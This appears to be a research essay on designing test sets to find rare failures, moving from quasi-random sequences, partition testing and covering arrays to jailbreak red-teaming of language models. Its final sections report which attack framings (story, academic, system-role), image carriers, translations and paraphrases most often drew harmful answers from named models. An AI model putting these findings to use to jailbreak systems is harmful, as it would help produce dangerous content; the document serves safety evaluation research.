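Computed sequences have a further weakness when there are many variables. To compute a coordinate of the nth Halton point, one writes n in some base, reverses its digits and puts them after the radix point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 become 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each coordinate uses a different prime as its base, with 227 for the 49th and 229 for the 50th. The numbers from 1 to 226 have a single digit in both bases, so for the first 226 points these two coordinates are n/227 and n/229, which are always almost equal. Those 226 tests can't find a failure that needs a high value of one and a low value of the other, however common it is among all inputs.

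Shuffling the digits breaks up this pattern, and Bousquet and colleagues recommend a Hammersley sequence with shuffled digits and a random shift. They also advise giving the smallest bases to the most important variables, which requires knowing which those are. In experiments by Cauwet and colleagues, even the shuffled sequences did somewhat worse when the important variables came last, whereas the order made no difference to Latin hypercubes. The Sobol sequence also scales poorly. It needs 2^d tests to put a point in every combination of upper and lower halves of the d axes, which is 64 tests for six variables and over 10¹⁵ for fifty. Bergstra and Bengio expected such sequences to behave much like random search when the variables are numerous relative to the budget.

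Cauwet and colleagues found little to gain from spacing, so they turned to the distribution from which the points are drawn. If the best setting comes from a known bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, the single point at the centre is typically closer to it than the nearest of n trials drawn from the same distribution, unless n grows exponentially with the number of variables. Concentrating trials towards the centre helped in their simulations. When they didn't know where the best settings lay, putting more trials near the edges often helped, because experts sometimes choose ranges that leave the best values at an extreme. Doing so improved random search, Latin hypercubes and a Hammersley sequence when they tuned twelve settings of an image model.

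Both changes violate the ceiling's assumption that all locations are equally likely, as did the 32-point grid that caught every five-dimensional cube. For a rare failure, spacing the tests more evenly can raise the hit probability by a few per cent at most, while information about where to look can raise it many times over. But a team with wrong information, such as one that concentrates on ordinary prompts when the failures lie among strange ones, does worse than if it had drawn uniformly.

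### Few variables, or few at a time

The phrase "low effective dimensionality" has two meanings, and the difference matters when searching for failures. Both come from *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension* (1997), in which Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen investigated why evenly spread points worked so well for pricing bundles of mortgages, a calculation with up to 360 variables.

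Their definitions use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which splits a function into pieces: one for each variable alone, one for each pair, one for each set of three, and so on. Each piece contains only the variation that smaller sets of variables can't account for, and the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the whole function. In the superposition sense, the effective dimension is the smallest r for which the pieces with at most r variables account for 99% of the variance. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest r for which the pieces that involve only the first r variables account for 99%. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) describes the superposition sense as concerning the order of the interactions, and the truncation sense as concerning the importance of the earliest coordinates. If the important variables are listed first, the truncation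 sense counts how many variables matter.

*Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) reports that, for one of the mortgage problems, the pieces that depend on a single variable carried about 99.96% of the variance. The variables hardly interacted, so the effective dimension in the superposition sense was 1, no matter how many of the 360 variables affected the price. A researcher could have studied the variables one by one and added up the results.

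A rare failure can be the reverse. Let three variables out of fifty matter, and let the system fail only when each lies in its own interval of length a. Score each input 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. With the three variables listed first, the effective dimension in the truncation sense is 3, which is low for a problem with fifty variables. In the superposition sense it is also 3, which is the highest value possible when only three variables matter. For a failure that needs k variables, the pieces with exactly j variables carry this share of the variance:

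C(k, j) × (1 − a)^j × a^(k−j) / (1 − a^k),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j variables out of k. For k = 3, the shares are as follows.

| Interval length (a) | Failure rate (v) | Single variables | Pairs | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 97.0% |

The rarer the failure, the more of its variance belongs to the full combination.

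The same percentages also show how far passing inputs are from failing. At a = 0.1, 2.7% of passing inputs have exactly one relevant variable wrong, 24.3% have two wrong and 73.0% have all three wrong. The formula is the same because each relevant variable is wrong with probability 1 − a, independently of the others, and dividing by 1 − a^k excludes the inputs with nothing wrong. Most passing inputs therefore need all three relevant variables changed before they fail.

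A team that starts from one prompt and varies one attribute at a time is therefore likely to miss the failure. Suppose it runs 1,000 tests, trying twenty random values for each of fifty attributes and always starting from the original prompt. Unless that prompt already has at least two of the three relevant attributes right, every variation passes and every attribute looks harmless. At a = 0.1, the team's chance of finding the failure is below 3%. A thousand independent random prompts have a 63% chance, because random search changes all the attributes at once and its chance of a hit depends only on v.

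High-order interactions also make conditions less favorable for even-spread designs. According to *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, these designs work best when the effective dimension is low and the parts of the function that depend on only a few variables are fairly smooth. A verdict that jumps from pass to fail at the edge of a small box meets neither condition.

Each relevant variable affects the failure rate on its own, but the effect is hard to detect. At a = 0.1, inputs with any one relevant variable right fail at a rate of 1 in 100, ten times the overall rate, and those with it wrong never fail. A team with thousands of recorded failures would easily notice this. But a thousand random tests produce only one failure on average, and 37% of such runs produce none. The analysis that Bergstra and Bengio used to identify the relevant settings worked because each of their trials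 returned an accuracy. A thousand passes would give it no variation to explain, so it could not distinguish the three attributes that matter from the 47 that don't.

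## Software testing: random tests, even spreading and covering arrays

In the cube calculations, the failure region could lie anywhere, and the designs differed little once failures were rare. In real programs, however, a programmer's mistake tends to cause failures only on particular inputs. Software testers have disagreed since the late 1970s about whether random testing is a sensible way to find such failures. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to two classic books. Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing in 1978 for the final testing of a program, while Glenford Myers called it "probably the poorest" method in his 1979 textbook.

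### Dividing the inputs into parts

The main systematic alternative was partition testing. The tester divides all possible inputs into parts that don't overlap, usually using the program's specification or code, and runs at least one test from each. For a program that calculates postage, the parts might be letters, domestic parcels and foreign parcels. One test per part would be enough to find every failure if the inputs within each part all passed or all failed together, but parts are very rarely that uniform.

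In 1984, Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and experiments. Partition testing found slightly more faults for the same number of tests, but the difference was so small that random testing probably took less effort per fault whenever dividing up the inputs took much work. Hamlet and Taylor didn't expect this, and in 1990 they repeated the comparison under other conditions, with similar results. They called it "certainly counterintuitive that the best systematic method is little improvement over the worst".

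Weyuker and Jeng explained the result mathematically in 1991. Partition testing does well when the division puts the failing inputs together in one part, but it can do much worse than random testing when they are mixed with many passing inputs in a large part that gets few tests. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, ten of which fail, and the budget is ten tests. Random testing has a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. A partition tester might divide the inputs into one part of 910 and nine parts of ten, and run one test from each. This is certain to find a failure if the ten failing inputs fill one of the small parts, but if they are all in the large part, the chance is only 10/910, or 1.1%.

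A tester can rule out the bad case by giving each part a number of tests in proportion to its size. Chen and Yu proved in the 1990s that this rule, called proportional sampling, never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are. To see why, let part i hold a share pᵢ of the inputs and have failure rate vᵢ, so that it gets npᵢ of the n tests. The chance that every test misses is the product of the terms (1 − vᵢ)^(npᵢ). The nth root of that product is a weighted geometric mean of the values 1 − vᵢ. It can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which is 1 − v, where v is the overall failure rate. The chance that every test misses is therefore at most (1 − v)ⁿ, which is the chance under random testing.

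In the example, the large part gets 91 of the 100 tests and each small part gets one. The hit probability is then 63.4% if all the failures lie in the large part, the same as for random testing, and 100% if they fill a small part. Chen and Yu later proved that every other allocation rule does worse than random testing for some arrangement of failures.

When the numbers don't divide evenly, the tester can start with one test per part, then give each additional test to the part with the lowest ratio of tests to inputs. The guarantee no longer holds strictly, but any loss should be small.

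The guarantee protects against a loss but does not ensure much gain. The most refined version divides the inputs into as many equal parts as there are tests and draws one test from each, like the jittered sampling in the previous section. On published programs with deliberately inserted faults, it improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, with results ranging from no measurable improvement to 27%.

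Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes partition testing, the stronger strategy, work more like random testing, the weaker one. Chen, Tse and Yu reply that partition testing isn't always stronger, and that most of its strength comes from dividing the inputs well. Since every part gets at least one test, the probability of finding a failure is at least as high as the failure rate of the part with the highest failure rate, however the other tests are allocated. They recommend proportional sampling only to testers who know nothing about where the failures are. A tester with good reason to suspect one part should test it more heavily.

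In red-teaming, the size of a part depends on the distribution of prompts. A team that writes the same number of prompts for every category of harm meets the proportionality condition only if the categories have equal shares of that distribution, and teams seldom specify the shares.

Random testing also lets a tester put an upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails. After 100 random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3%, since a program with a higher rate would pass all 100 less than one time in twenty. The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Partition testing supports a similar bound, but on an average of the parts' failure rates, weighted by how many tests each part received. That average equals the program's failure rate only in special cases.

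### Points, strips and blocks

Two programs with the same failure rate can differ in where their failures lie. Testers distinguish three patterns, which are easiest to picture for a program with two input variables, whose possible inputs form a square. In a point pattern, failures are single inputs or tiny regions scattered across the square. In a strip pattern, they form a narrow band, and in a block pattern, they form one or a few compact regions.

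*Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which the failing inputs form a strip. A program takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 10. It should check whether x + y is greater than 4, but the programmer has written 3 instead. The program goes wrong whenever the sum is above 3 and no more than 4, a diagonal band covering 3.5% of the square of possible inputs. If the input (2.2, 2.2) passes, then (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice for the next test, because a neighbour of a passing input will probably pass too.

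Adaptive random testing avoids tests close to earlier ones. In the original version, the tester draws ten random candidates, measures the distance from each to its nearest earlier test, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance. Suppose there is one variable, with earlier tests at 0.2 and 0.9. Candidates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05 from their nearest earlier tests, so the next test is at 0.5. Despite its name, the method is closer to an even-spread design than to adaptive search, because it uses only the positions of the earlier tests, all of which have passed.

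Chen and colleagues tried the method on twelve small numerical programs with inserted faults, whose failure rates ranged from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 550. They counted the tests up to the first failure and averaged the counts across 3,000 runs. On nine programs, the method needed 34% to 52% fewer tests than random testing. A program called cel took 1,608 tests on average instead of 3,065. On the other three, the method needed 1% to 11% fewer tests. The failures in those three formed point patterns, where an input's distance from a passing input doesn't help predict whether it will fail.

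A saving of 52% is slightly more than the theoretical maximum of half, but that limit assumes a failure region is equally likely to be anywhere. Each program's failure region stayed in one place, so a method that happened to favour that place could exceed the limit.

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that later work found adaptive random testing helps most when failure regions are few and compact and there are few input variables. Outside these conditions, it can perform the same as random testing or worse.

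### The price of measuring distances

The savings above are in the number of tests and don't include the time taken to choose them. Each new candidate has to be compared with every earlier test, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tests. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in a paper subtitled *An Illusion of Effectiveness*, argued that this makes the method impractical for most purposes. Their study was the largest of adaptive random testing up to that time, with nearly ten trillion tests and 3,727 mutants (copies of programs with one small automatic change each).

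One mutant, a version of a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, failed on about 15 inputs in a million. Adaptive random testing brought no statistically detectable reduction in the number of tests needed to find the failure. It took 47.7 minutes on average, nearly 280,000 times as long as the 10.3 milliseconds that random testing took.

Arcuri and Briand also calculated when the method would be worthwhile if it halved the number of tests. At this failure rate, random testing needs about 66,000 tests on average, so the method would need about 33,000. Choosing each of those from ten candidates takes about 5.5 billion distance calculations in total, or about 165,000 for every test saved. The method is therefore worthwhile only if running a test takes at least 165,000 times as long as calculating a distance. The required ratio is roughly 10/(4v), where v is the failure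 rate, so it rises as failures become rarer, reaching 2.5 million for a failure rate of one in a million.

They thought such slow tests were unlikely in practice, but these may be ordinary for a language model. If calculating a distance takes a microsecond, the method breaks even at 0.17 seconds per test, and a model often takes longer than that to write an answer.

Arcuri and Briand found that, with fixed budgets of 15 to 50 tests, spreading the tests evenly raised the chance of finding a failure, but the chance remained too low for a tester to expect to find one. At the triangle program's failure rate, 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and spacing them perfectly would hardly change this.

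They argued that earlier studies had made the method look good by using programs with unrealistically high failure rates, choosing few programs, inserting faults unsystematically, and counting tests instead of measuring time.

One of the papers they criticized came from Bertrand Meyer's group, which had extended the method to object-oriented programs. Meyer defends the paper in *Testing insights* but largely concedes the argument about time. The paper had reported in bold type that the method took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault. Meyer agrees that a testing strategy should be judged by how many faults it finds in a given time, and says the paper should have used that measure.

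Meyer's own objection is to mutants, which are programs that have been changed automatically to introduce faults. Such changes are good at imitating slips, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but compilers and simple tests catch those anyway. In Meyer's experience, automatic changes don't reproduce the important faults, which come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. Meyer's group therefore tests only delivered software with its original faults.

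The objection weakens Arcuri and Briand's conclusions about the shapes of real failure regions, which they studied using the 780 mutants hardest to detect. It applies equally to the favourable results on the twelve numerical programs, which also contained inserted faults. It doesn't affect the calculation of total testing time, which depends only on the failure rate and the time per test.

*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) removes most of the overhead. The method keeps a running count of the short character sequences in all earlier tests. It then generates ten candidate tests and runs the one that would make the counts most even, as measured by entropy. Each candidate is compared once with the counts instead of with every earlier test, so for the method to be worthwhile, a test has to take only about ten times as long as an entropy calculation.

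On a program that recognizes palindromes, with an inserted fault that random inputs rarely triggered, the new method was 2.6 to 3.4 times as likely as random testing to find the failure. Even spacing alone can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1.58, so the preference for varied strings must also have shifted the inputs towards those that failed. In tests of six web applications, where a test took seconds and an entropy calculation took milliseconds, the method reached four times as many unique parts of the applications as random testing did. However, this kind of coverage may not correlate closely with the number of faults.

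Adaptive random testing needs a distance measure that reflects how the program behaves, which is hard to find for text. Huang and colleagues describe a program that checks dates. By ordinary measures of string distance, "2019-01-31" is much closer to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24", but the first and last are valid dates, so the program probably treats them alike. Similarly, changing one word of a prompt may turn a refusal into an answer, while a complete paraphrase may change nothing.

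### How many conditions a failure needs

Failing inputs can be described by the conditions they share as well as by the distance between them. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how many input conditions had to hold together before a program failed. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the failure has two conditions. Many programs have dozens of settings, so the answer determines how much testing is enough.

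*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) combines earlier studies with a new analysis of 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. The earlier studies covered 15 years of medical device recalls, the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and the planning software of a NASA spacecraft.

| Software | Failures found or triggered by one or two conditions | Most conditions needed |
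|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | 97% | 4 |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | more than 70% | 6 |
| NASA planner: correctness of plans and success in finding them | more than 80% | not studied |
| NASA planner: engine and interfaces | about half | not studied |

No failure in any of the software needed more than six conditions, and some disasters needed only one. For example, the American warship Yorktown lost its whole network and could not operate after a zero in one database field led to a division by zero.

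According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure involves more than t parameters, testing every combination of values for every set of t parameters is nearly as good as testing every input. NIST recommends a t of four to six where strong assurance is needed.

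The evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to analyse. Of 342 recalls of devices with software, only 109 had enough detail. A failure that needs ten conditions, each of which holds in one use out of ten, would occur once in ten billion uses and might never reach a bug database, so the absence of such failures from the record is weak evidence that they don't exist. Some failures may also have needed fewer conditions than reported. In the browser and server reports, Kuhn's earlier study counted conditions as necessary when this was unclear, which may have inflated some of the counts of five or six.

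The pattern probably arises because most conditions that programmers write involve only one or two variables, so most mistakes in them do too. Kuhn (2016), in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, examined 7,685 conditions from "if" and "while" statements in aircraft software. The number of variables per condition was distributed similarly to the number involved in failures of untested software. A language model's refusals come from trained weights, not written conditions, so this reason for expecting low-order failures doesn't apply to them.

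### Thirty-four switches

Under the interaction rule, any single failure has low effective dimensionality, the property that led Bergstra and Bengio to recommend random search. Software testers see the same pattern but use covering arrays, and an example from Kuhn helps explain why.

A device with 34 on-off switches has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible settings, and its software must respond correctly to every one. If no failure depends on more than three switches, 33 tests are enough to be certain of triggering every failure, though the tester must still notice when a response is wrong. If failures can depend on four switches, 85 tests are enough.

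Thirty-three tests are enough because each one checks many combinations at once. There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches out of 34, and each group of three has eight settings, from all off to all on, which makes 47,872 three-way settings. Each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers 5,984 of these settings, one for each group. Together, the tests cover about four times as many settings as required, counting repeats, and the construction ensures that every setting appears at least once.

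Random tests do almost as well for any one failure. A random test contains a given three-way setting with probability 1/8, so at least one of 33 random tests contains it with probability 1 − (7/8)³³, or 98.8%. But each of the 47,872 settings has a 1.2% chance of being missed, so on average 584 of them never occur. It takes 81 random tests to bring the expected number of missing settings below one. For four-way settings, 85 random tests miss about 3,076 out of 742,016.

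A tester therefore gains little from the covering array if the program has one fault, and more if it has many. Different faults usually involve different switches, so a tester who has to find all of them needs to cover every group of three switches. A person tuning a neural network can stop after finding one good setting.

The array also works because each switch has only two values. A failure that needs three particular switch positions occurs on one input in eight, far more often than a rare jailbreak. The expected number of hits in 33 tests is more than four, and a well-arranged set of tests can guarantee at least one. Bergstra and Bengio's learning rates vary continuously, so a finite test set can't contain every combination of values and may miss the good ones.

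A covering array isn't guaranteed to find a failure that involves more variables than the array was built for. A failure that requires ten switches to be in particular positions occurs on one input in 1,024. If every such combination is equally likely to be the faulty one, 33 tests of any design have at most a 3.2% chance of finding it.

Covering arrays can handle many variables but not many values per variable. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it grows with the number of values raised to the power t, where t is the number of variables in each combination to be covered. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. Covering every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and one program for building arrays did it with 180. Covering every four-way combination takes at least 10,000 tests,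 and around 20,000 in practice. By calculation, 20,000 random tests would find a given four-way failure with probability 86%, while a team that can run only 1,000 tests has at most a 10% chance with any design.

The tester must first divide variables with a large or continuous range into classes, and the guarantee holds only if all values in a class behave alike. The same applies to text input. No array can contain every possible string, so the tester lists properties such as length, quotation marks and blanks. Kuhn describes a search-and-replace function that failed when both the search string and its replacement were one character long. In Kuhn's example, seven properties give 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover every pair. These tests find the one-character fault because the tester listed string length as a property, and they would vary an unlisted property only by chance.

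### Covering arrays and random tests compared

NIST had already tested how web browsers handle events such as mouse clicks, using all 36,626 combinations of selected values, so it could compare smaller test sets with the complete results. Four-way arrays found all 72 failures with 1,818 tests, 5% of the full set. The arrays for pairs and for three-way combinations found only 27, so a tester who relied on the popular method of testing all pairs would have missed most of the failures.

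A comparison with random tests was closer. Kuhn's example is a program that simulates computer networks. It has 14 parameters and about 31 million configurations, some of which cause a deadlock, where all traffic stops. With 28 tests, the array for pairs found no deadlocks, and random testing found an average of between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the length of the simulation. With 161 tests, the two methods were about equal, at two or three deadlocks. With 752 tests, the four-way array found 14 deadlocks at every simulation length, and random testing averaged between 10 and 13.

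Kuhn divides the 14 deadlocks by the number of possible configurations and concludes that they are extremely rare, at 4.4 in ten million. This is a mistake, because the 14 came from only 752 tests. Random testing found a deadlock in about 1.6% of its tests, which implies that roughly half a million configurations deadlock. The trial is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, and a difference of two or three deadlocks in a single array could be due to chance. Kuhn is still right that a configuration users would almost never choose by accident is much more likely to cause harm if an attacker is looking for it.

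Random testing gets closer to covering arrays in effectiveness as systems grow. *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) proves that the two become equally effective as the number of features approaches infinity, if any combination of features is allowed. In Kuhn's figures for ten switches, an array for three-way settings needs 13 tests, and 13 random tests have an 82% chance of containing a given setting. For 34 switches, the array needs 33 tests, and 33 random tests have a 98.8% chance. Building an array for hundreds or thousands of features also takes a lot of computation, so random testing may be the better choice for large systems. It still gives a known minimum chance of success when the budget is too small to complete an array.

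Constraints between features can reverse this conclusion. Suppose one feature can be on only when twenty others are off. Only one valid configuration has the feature on and over a million have it off, so random draws from the valid configurations will almost never test it. A covering array must include that one configuration. Arcuri and Briand show that under constraints there is no limit to how much worse random testing can be.

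*An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tested all three methods on nine real programs in 1,683 scenarios, which varied the failure rate and how much the tester knew about the parameters and constraints. The methods differed significantly when failure rates were relatively low. Covering arrays did at least as well as the other methods in 98% of all scenarios. Adaptive random testing matched them in 96%, but on heavily constrained programs it could take up to 3.5 times as much computation to run. When a program had many constraints and the tester had no information about them, a large set of random tests was as effective as either alternative and took much less computation to generate.

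In the calculation for the cube, the advantage of a better design disappeared as failures became rarer. The result for low failure rates is consistent with this if "low" means low enough that random tests often miss the failures but high enough that a good design finds them. Many jailbreaks may be too rare to fall in that range.

*Advice on measuring a test set* has also improved. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways to judge a test set before running it, using 295,624 sets for eight open-source projects. The share of value combinations that a set contains was a valid predictor of how many faults it would find. Measures of how evenly the tests are distributed generally took less computation. The study does little to change the case for covering arrays, but a tester can measure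 the share of combinations in tests from any source. Someone who has run a few hundred random tests can identify which combinations are missing and write further tests for only those.

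## Jailbreak benchmarks built as grids of prompt attributes

If every attribute of a prompt comes from a short list, a team may be able to test all the combinations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMJailBench* for models that accept images as well as text. They crossed 272 harmful requests with six framings, five kinds of accompanying image and two carriers. A framing is the setting in which a request appears, such as a story or an academic analysis. A carrier is either typed text or a picture of the same words.

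The full grid has 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 items, and Wang and colleagues ran all of them on 16 models. GPT-5 graded every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 meant the answer gave usable help, and it counted as a failure. On answers that human experts also graded, the failure rates based on GPT-5's grades and the experts' grades differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Which factors mattered

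On average, the 16 models failed on 64% of prompts framed as a story and 23% of prompts that assigned the model a system role. Failure rates varied much less across the five kinds of image, from 43% for a dangerous scene to 48% for an authorization document. Models failed 51% of the time when the instructions were typed and 41% of the time when they were shown in an image. Models sometimes misread the instructions in images, but excluding those cases hardly narrows the gap.

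These averages hide large differences between models. The ranges below are the highest failure rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Model | Failure rate | Range across framings | Range across images | Range across carriers | Framing with most failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 78% | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 | Story |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | Academic |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 41% | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 | Story |
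| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 44.3 | 6.9 | 34.6 | Academic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Structured completion |
| GPT-5 | 2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | Structured completion |

The story framing caused the most failures on eight models, structured completion on five and the academic framing on three. The system-role framing produced no harmful answers in 2,720 attempts on GPT-5 or on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it worked 80% of the time on GLM-4.6V. The direction of an effect can also depend on the model. In the MLCommons benchmark of Maple and colleagues, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to the same requests in plain words, possibly because they detected the disguise.

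Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation, although by their own measure, the range across individual requests was larger than the range across framings on 14 of the 16 models. The two ranges aren't comparable, because 272 requests tested 60 times each will usually show a wider range than six framings tested 2,720 times each.

Analysis of variance gives a fairer comparison, and the published rates are enough to calculate part of it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, framing alone accounts for 46% of the variance between passing and failing items, and image and carrier account for less than 0.1% each. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, carrier accounts for 26% and framing for 6%. Bergstra and Bengio found a similar pattern when tuning neural networks, where a few factors matter but which ones matter changes from case to case.

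For GPT-5, which had the fewest failures, framing by contrast accounts for 4.5% of the variance, carrier for 1.6% and image for almost nothing. The range across requests was 13.3 points, so the requests themselves account for at most about 11%. At least 82% of the variance therefore comes from particular combinations of factors, or from chance, because each item was answered only once. In the cube calculations, too, combinations accounted for more of the variance as failures became rarer.

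MMJailBench therefore has low effective dimensionality only in the sense that one or two of its four factors are nearly irrelevant for most models. The effects of the remaining factors are not necessarily additive. We also can't infer much about how many properties of a prompt matter, because Wang and colleagues chose the four factors in advance.

The values chosen for the grid also affect which factors appear irrelevant. All five kinds of image in the grid relate to the request. In a separate comparison, the failure rate was 35% with no image and 37% with a blank one, and adding an authorization document raised it by 13 points. Had the grid included a no-image condition, the image factor would have looked much more important.

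### What changes when the values are categories

A full grid over categories leaves no untested values between its points, unlike the three-by-three grid in the nine-trial picture. The list of categories can still be incomplete, and neither a grid nor random search tests a framing that is missing from it.

Irrelevant factors still waste tests. Suppose that image and carrier make no difference and that a team can run only 1,632 tests, a tenth of the grid. That is enough to test each of the 272 × 6 = 1,632 pairs of request and framing once. A smaller grid that keeps all ten combinations of image and carrier covers only 163 of those pairs, each ten times. Random draws without repeats cover about 1,060. Testing every pair once while rotating through the images and carriers covers all 1,632.

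The full grid is far larger than necessary for estimating averages. Wang and colleagues also drew a sample of 1,500 items, balanced across harm categories, framings, images and carriers. Its failure rates differed from the full grid's by 0.8 percentage points on average and 3.5 at most. A purely random sample of that size would have a standard error of at most 1.3 points for a model's overall rate. But it would probably miss a very rare failure. If only one of the 16,320 items failed, a sample of 1,500 would have a 9% chance of including it.

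A full grid adds a clean estimate of how factors combine. Each value of a factor appears equally often with every value of the others, so a team can compare framings without worrying that one happened to get easier requests. The team can also measure an interaction by calculating how much the difference between two framings changes from one request to another.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren et al., 2026) tested four models on 363 scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Pixtral Large's failure rate fell from about 50% in English to 32% in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31% to 36%. These changes differ by about 23 points, which is the size of the interaction between language and model. Different people rated the answers in each language, so the average difference between languages may partly reflect the raters. However, if the Spanish-speaking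 raters had simply been more lenient, both models' rates would have fallen.

In Spanish, role-play attacks also became less effective, and attacks using explicit images became more effective. A team that tested every attack in English and then a single attack in Spanish would have missed this.

Uncertain grading makes interactions harder to measure. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that two components of role-play prompts, a scenario and a suffix, together raised the rate of harmful answers by 35 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. Depending on how the unclear answers are labelled, that figure could be anywhere from −10 to 64.

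Individual failures may not follow a simple pattern even when average success rates do. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 combinations of two settings of an attack called bijection learning, using the same 100 requests each time. On Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the success rate ranged from 0% to 81%, with a mean of 16%. They describe a strong interaction between the settings, but by their figures it accounts for less than 4% of the variance among the 36 rates, compared with 88% for one setting and 9% for the other.

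Fixing both settings at the values with the best averages would break 81 of the 100 requests. Fixing only the more important setting and varying the other would break 95. Reaching all 100 took the full set of 36 combinations, because some requests broke only under combinations with poor average results.

### Different wordings in the same cell

A cell in such a table specifies a request, a framing and perhaps a language, but many prompts fit that description. MMJailBench uses one template for each framing, so its results for "story" all come from a single story template. Testing one prompt per cell works well only if other prompts in the same cell would get similar answers.

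*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured variation within the cells of a grid of judge instructions, where the judge is the model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The instructions had the judge assess answers either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it an expert persona or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of the instructions for each of the four combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied all twelve to the same answers, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

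For DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Averaged over the six models, the largest difference between versions in the same cell was 10.8 points, while each of the two designed factors made a difference of 2 to 3 points. This comparison favours wording because it sets the widest gap in any cell against differences between averages. However, wording also had the largest effect in a like-for-like comparison for DeepSeek V3. The three sets of wordings averaged 24%, 19% and 36%, a spread of 17 points, compared with 7 for the method of assessment and 2 for the persona.

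For DeepSeek V3, the third wording was the strictest in every cell, so the variation within cells was not just noise. The third wordings probably shared a property that Zhang's table had no column for. A red team's table may also leave out such properties.

The experiment shows that two labels can leave most of a language model's behaviour unexplained. It can't show how much rewording affects a model under attack, because the attacked models' answers stayed the same throughout. It also can't show which instructions were right, because there were no human labels for comparison.

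The choice of judge can affect measured success rates more than the prompt attributes that a grid is meant to compare. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the same eight attacks on three models had an average success rate of 68%, 20% or 27%, depending on the scoring procedure. One attack's success rate was 53% under the procedure that ranked it first and 7% under another.

The most direct evidence about the prompts themselves comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 370 harmful requests. Each request was given in the standard wording, as a paraphrase, in Chinese translation, in a mixture of English and Chinese, and as an indirect question. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and average failure rates changed little. But between 5% and 13% of the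 requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 14.9% of requests in the standard wording and on 6.5% to 14.3% in each of the other four forms. Because different requests failed in different forms, it failed on 27.8% in at least one of the five. On average across the models, testing one form found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five, and testing three forms found 85%.

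Random variation between runs doesn't explain these results. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0, at which a model almost always chooses the most probable next token. Repeating the standard wording five times on two of the models produced no new failures among the 370 requests.

However, not all of their forms are variations within a cell. A red team could list translation and indirect questions as separate attributes, and most tables would ignore only the paraphrase. Three of the four rewrites came from the same translation software, so other rewordings might expose more failures.

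*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) varied only the wording of its queries. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful output within 100 samples for 11 of 100 harmful queries in their original wording, and for 61 when each query was replaced by its most harmful paraphrase. The count rose from 5 to 31 for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the increase comes from choosing the worst of several paraphrases after seeing the results, which amounts to giving each query more attempts. Even so, the increase is large enough that it is risky to treat a grid cell as safe because one prompt passed.

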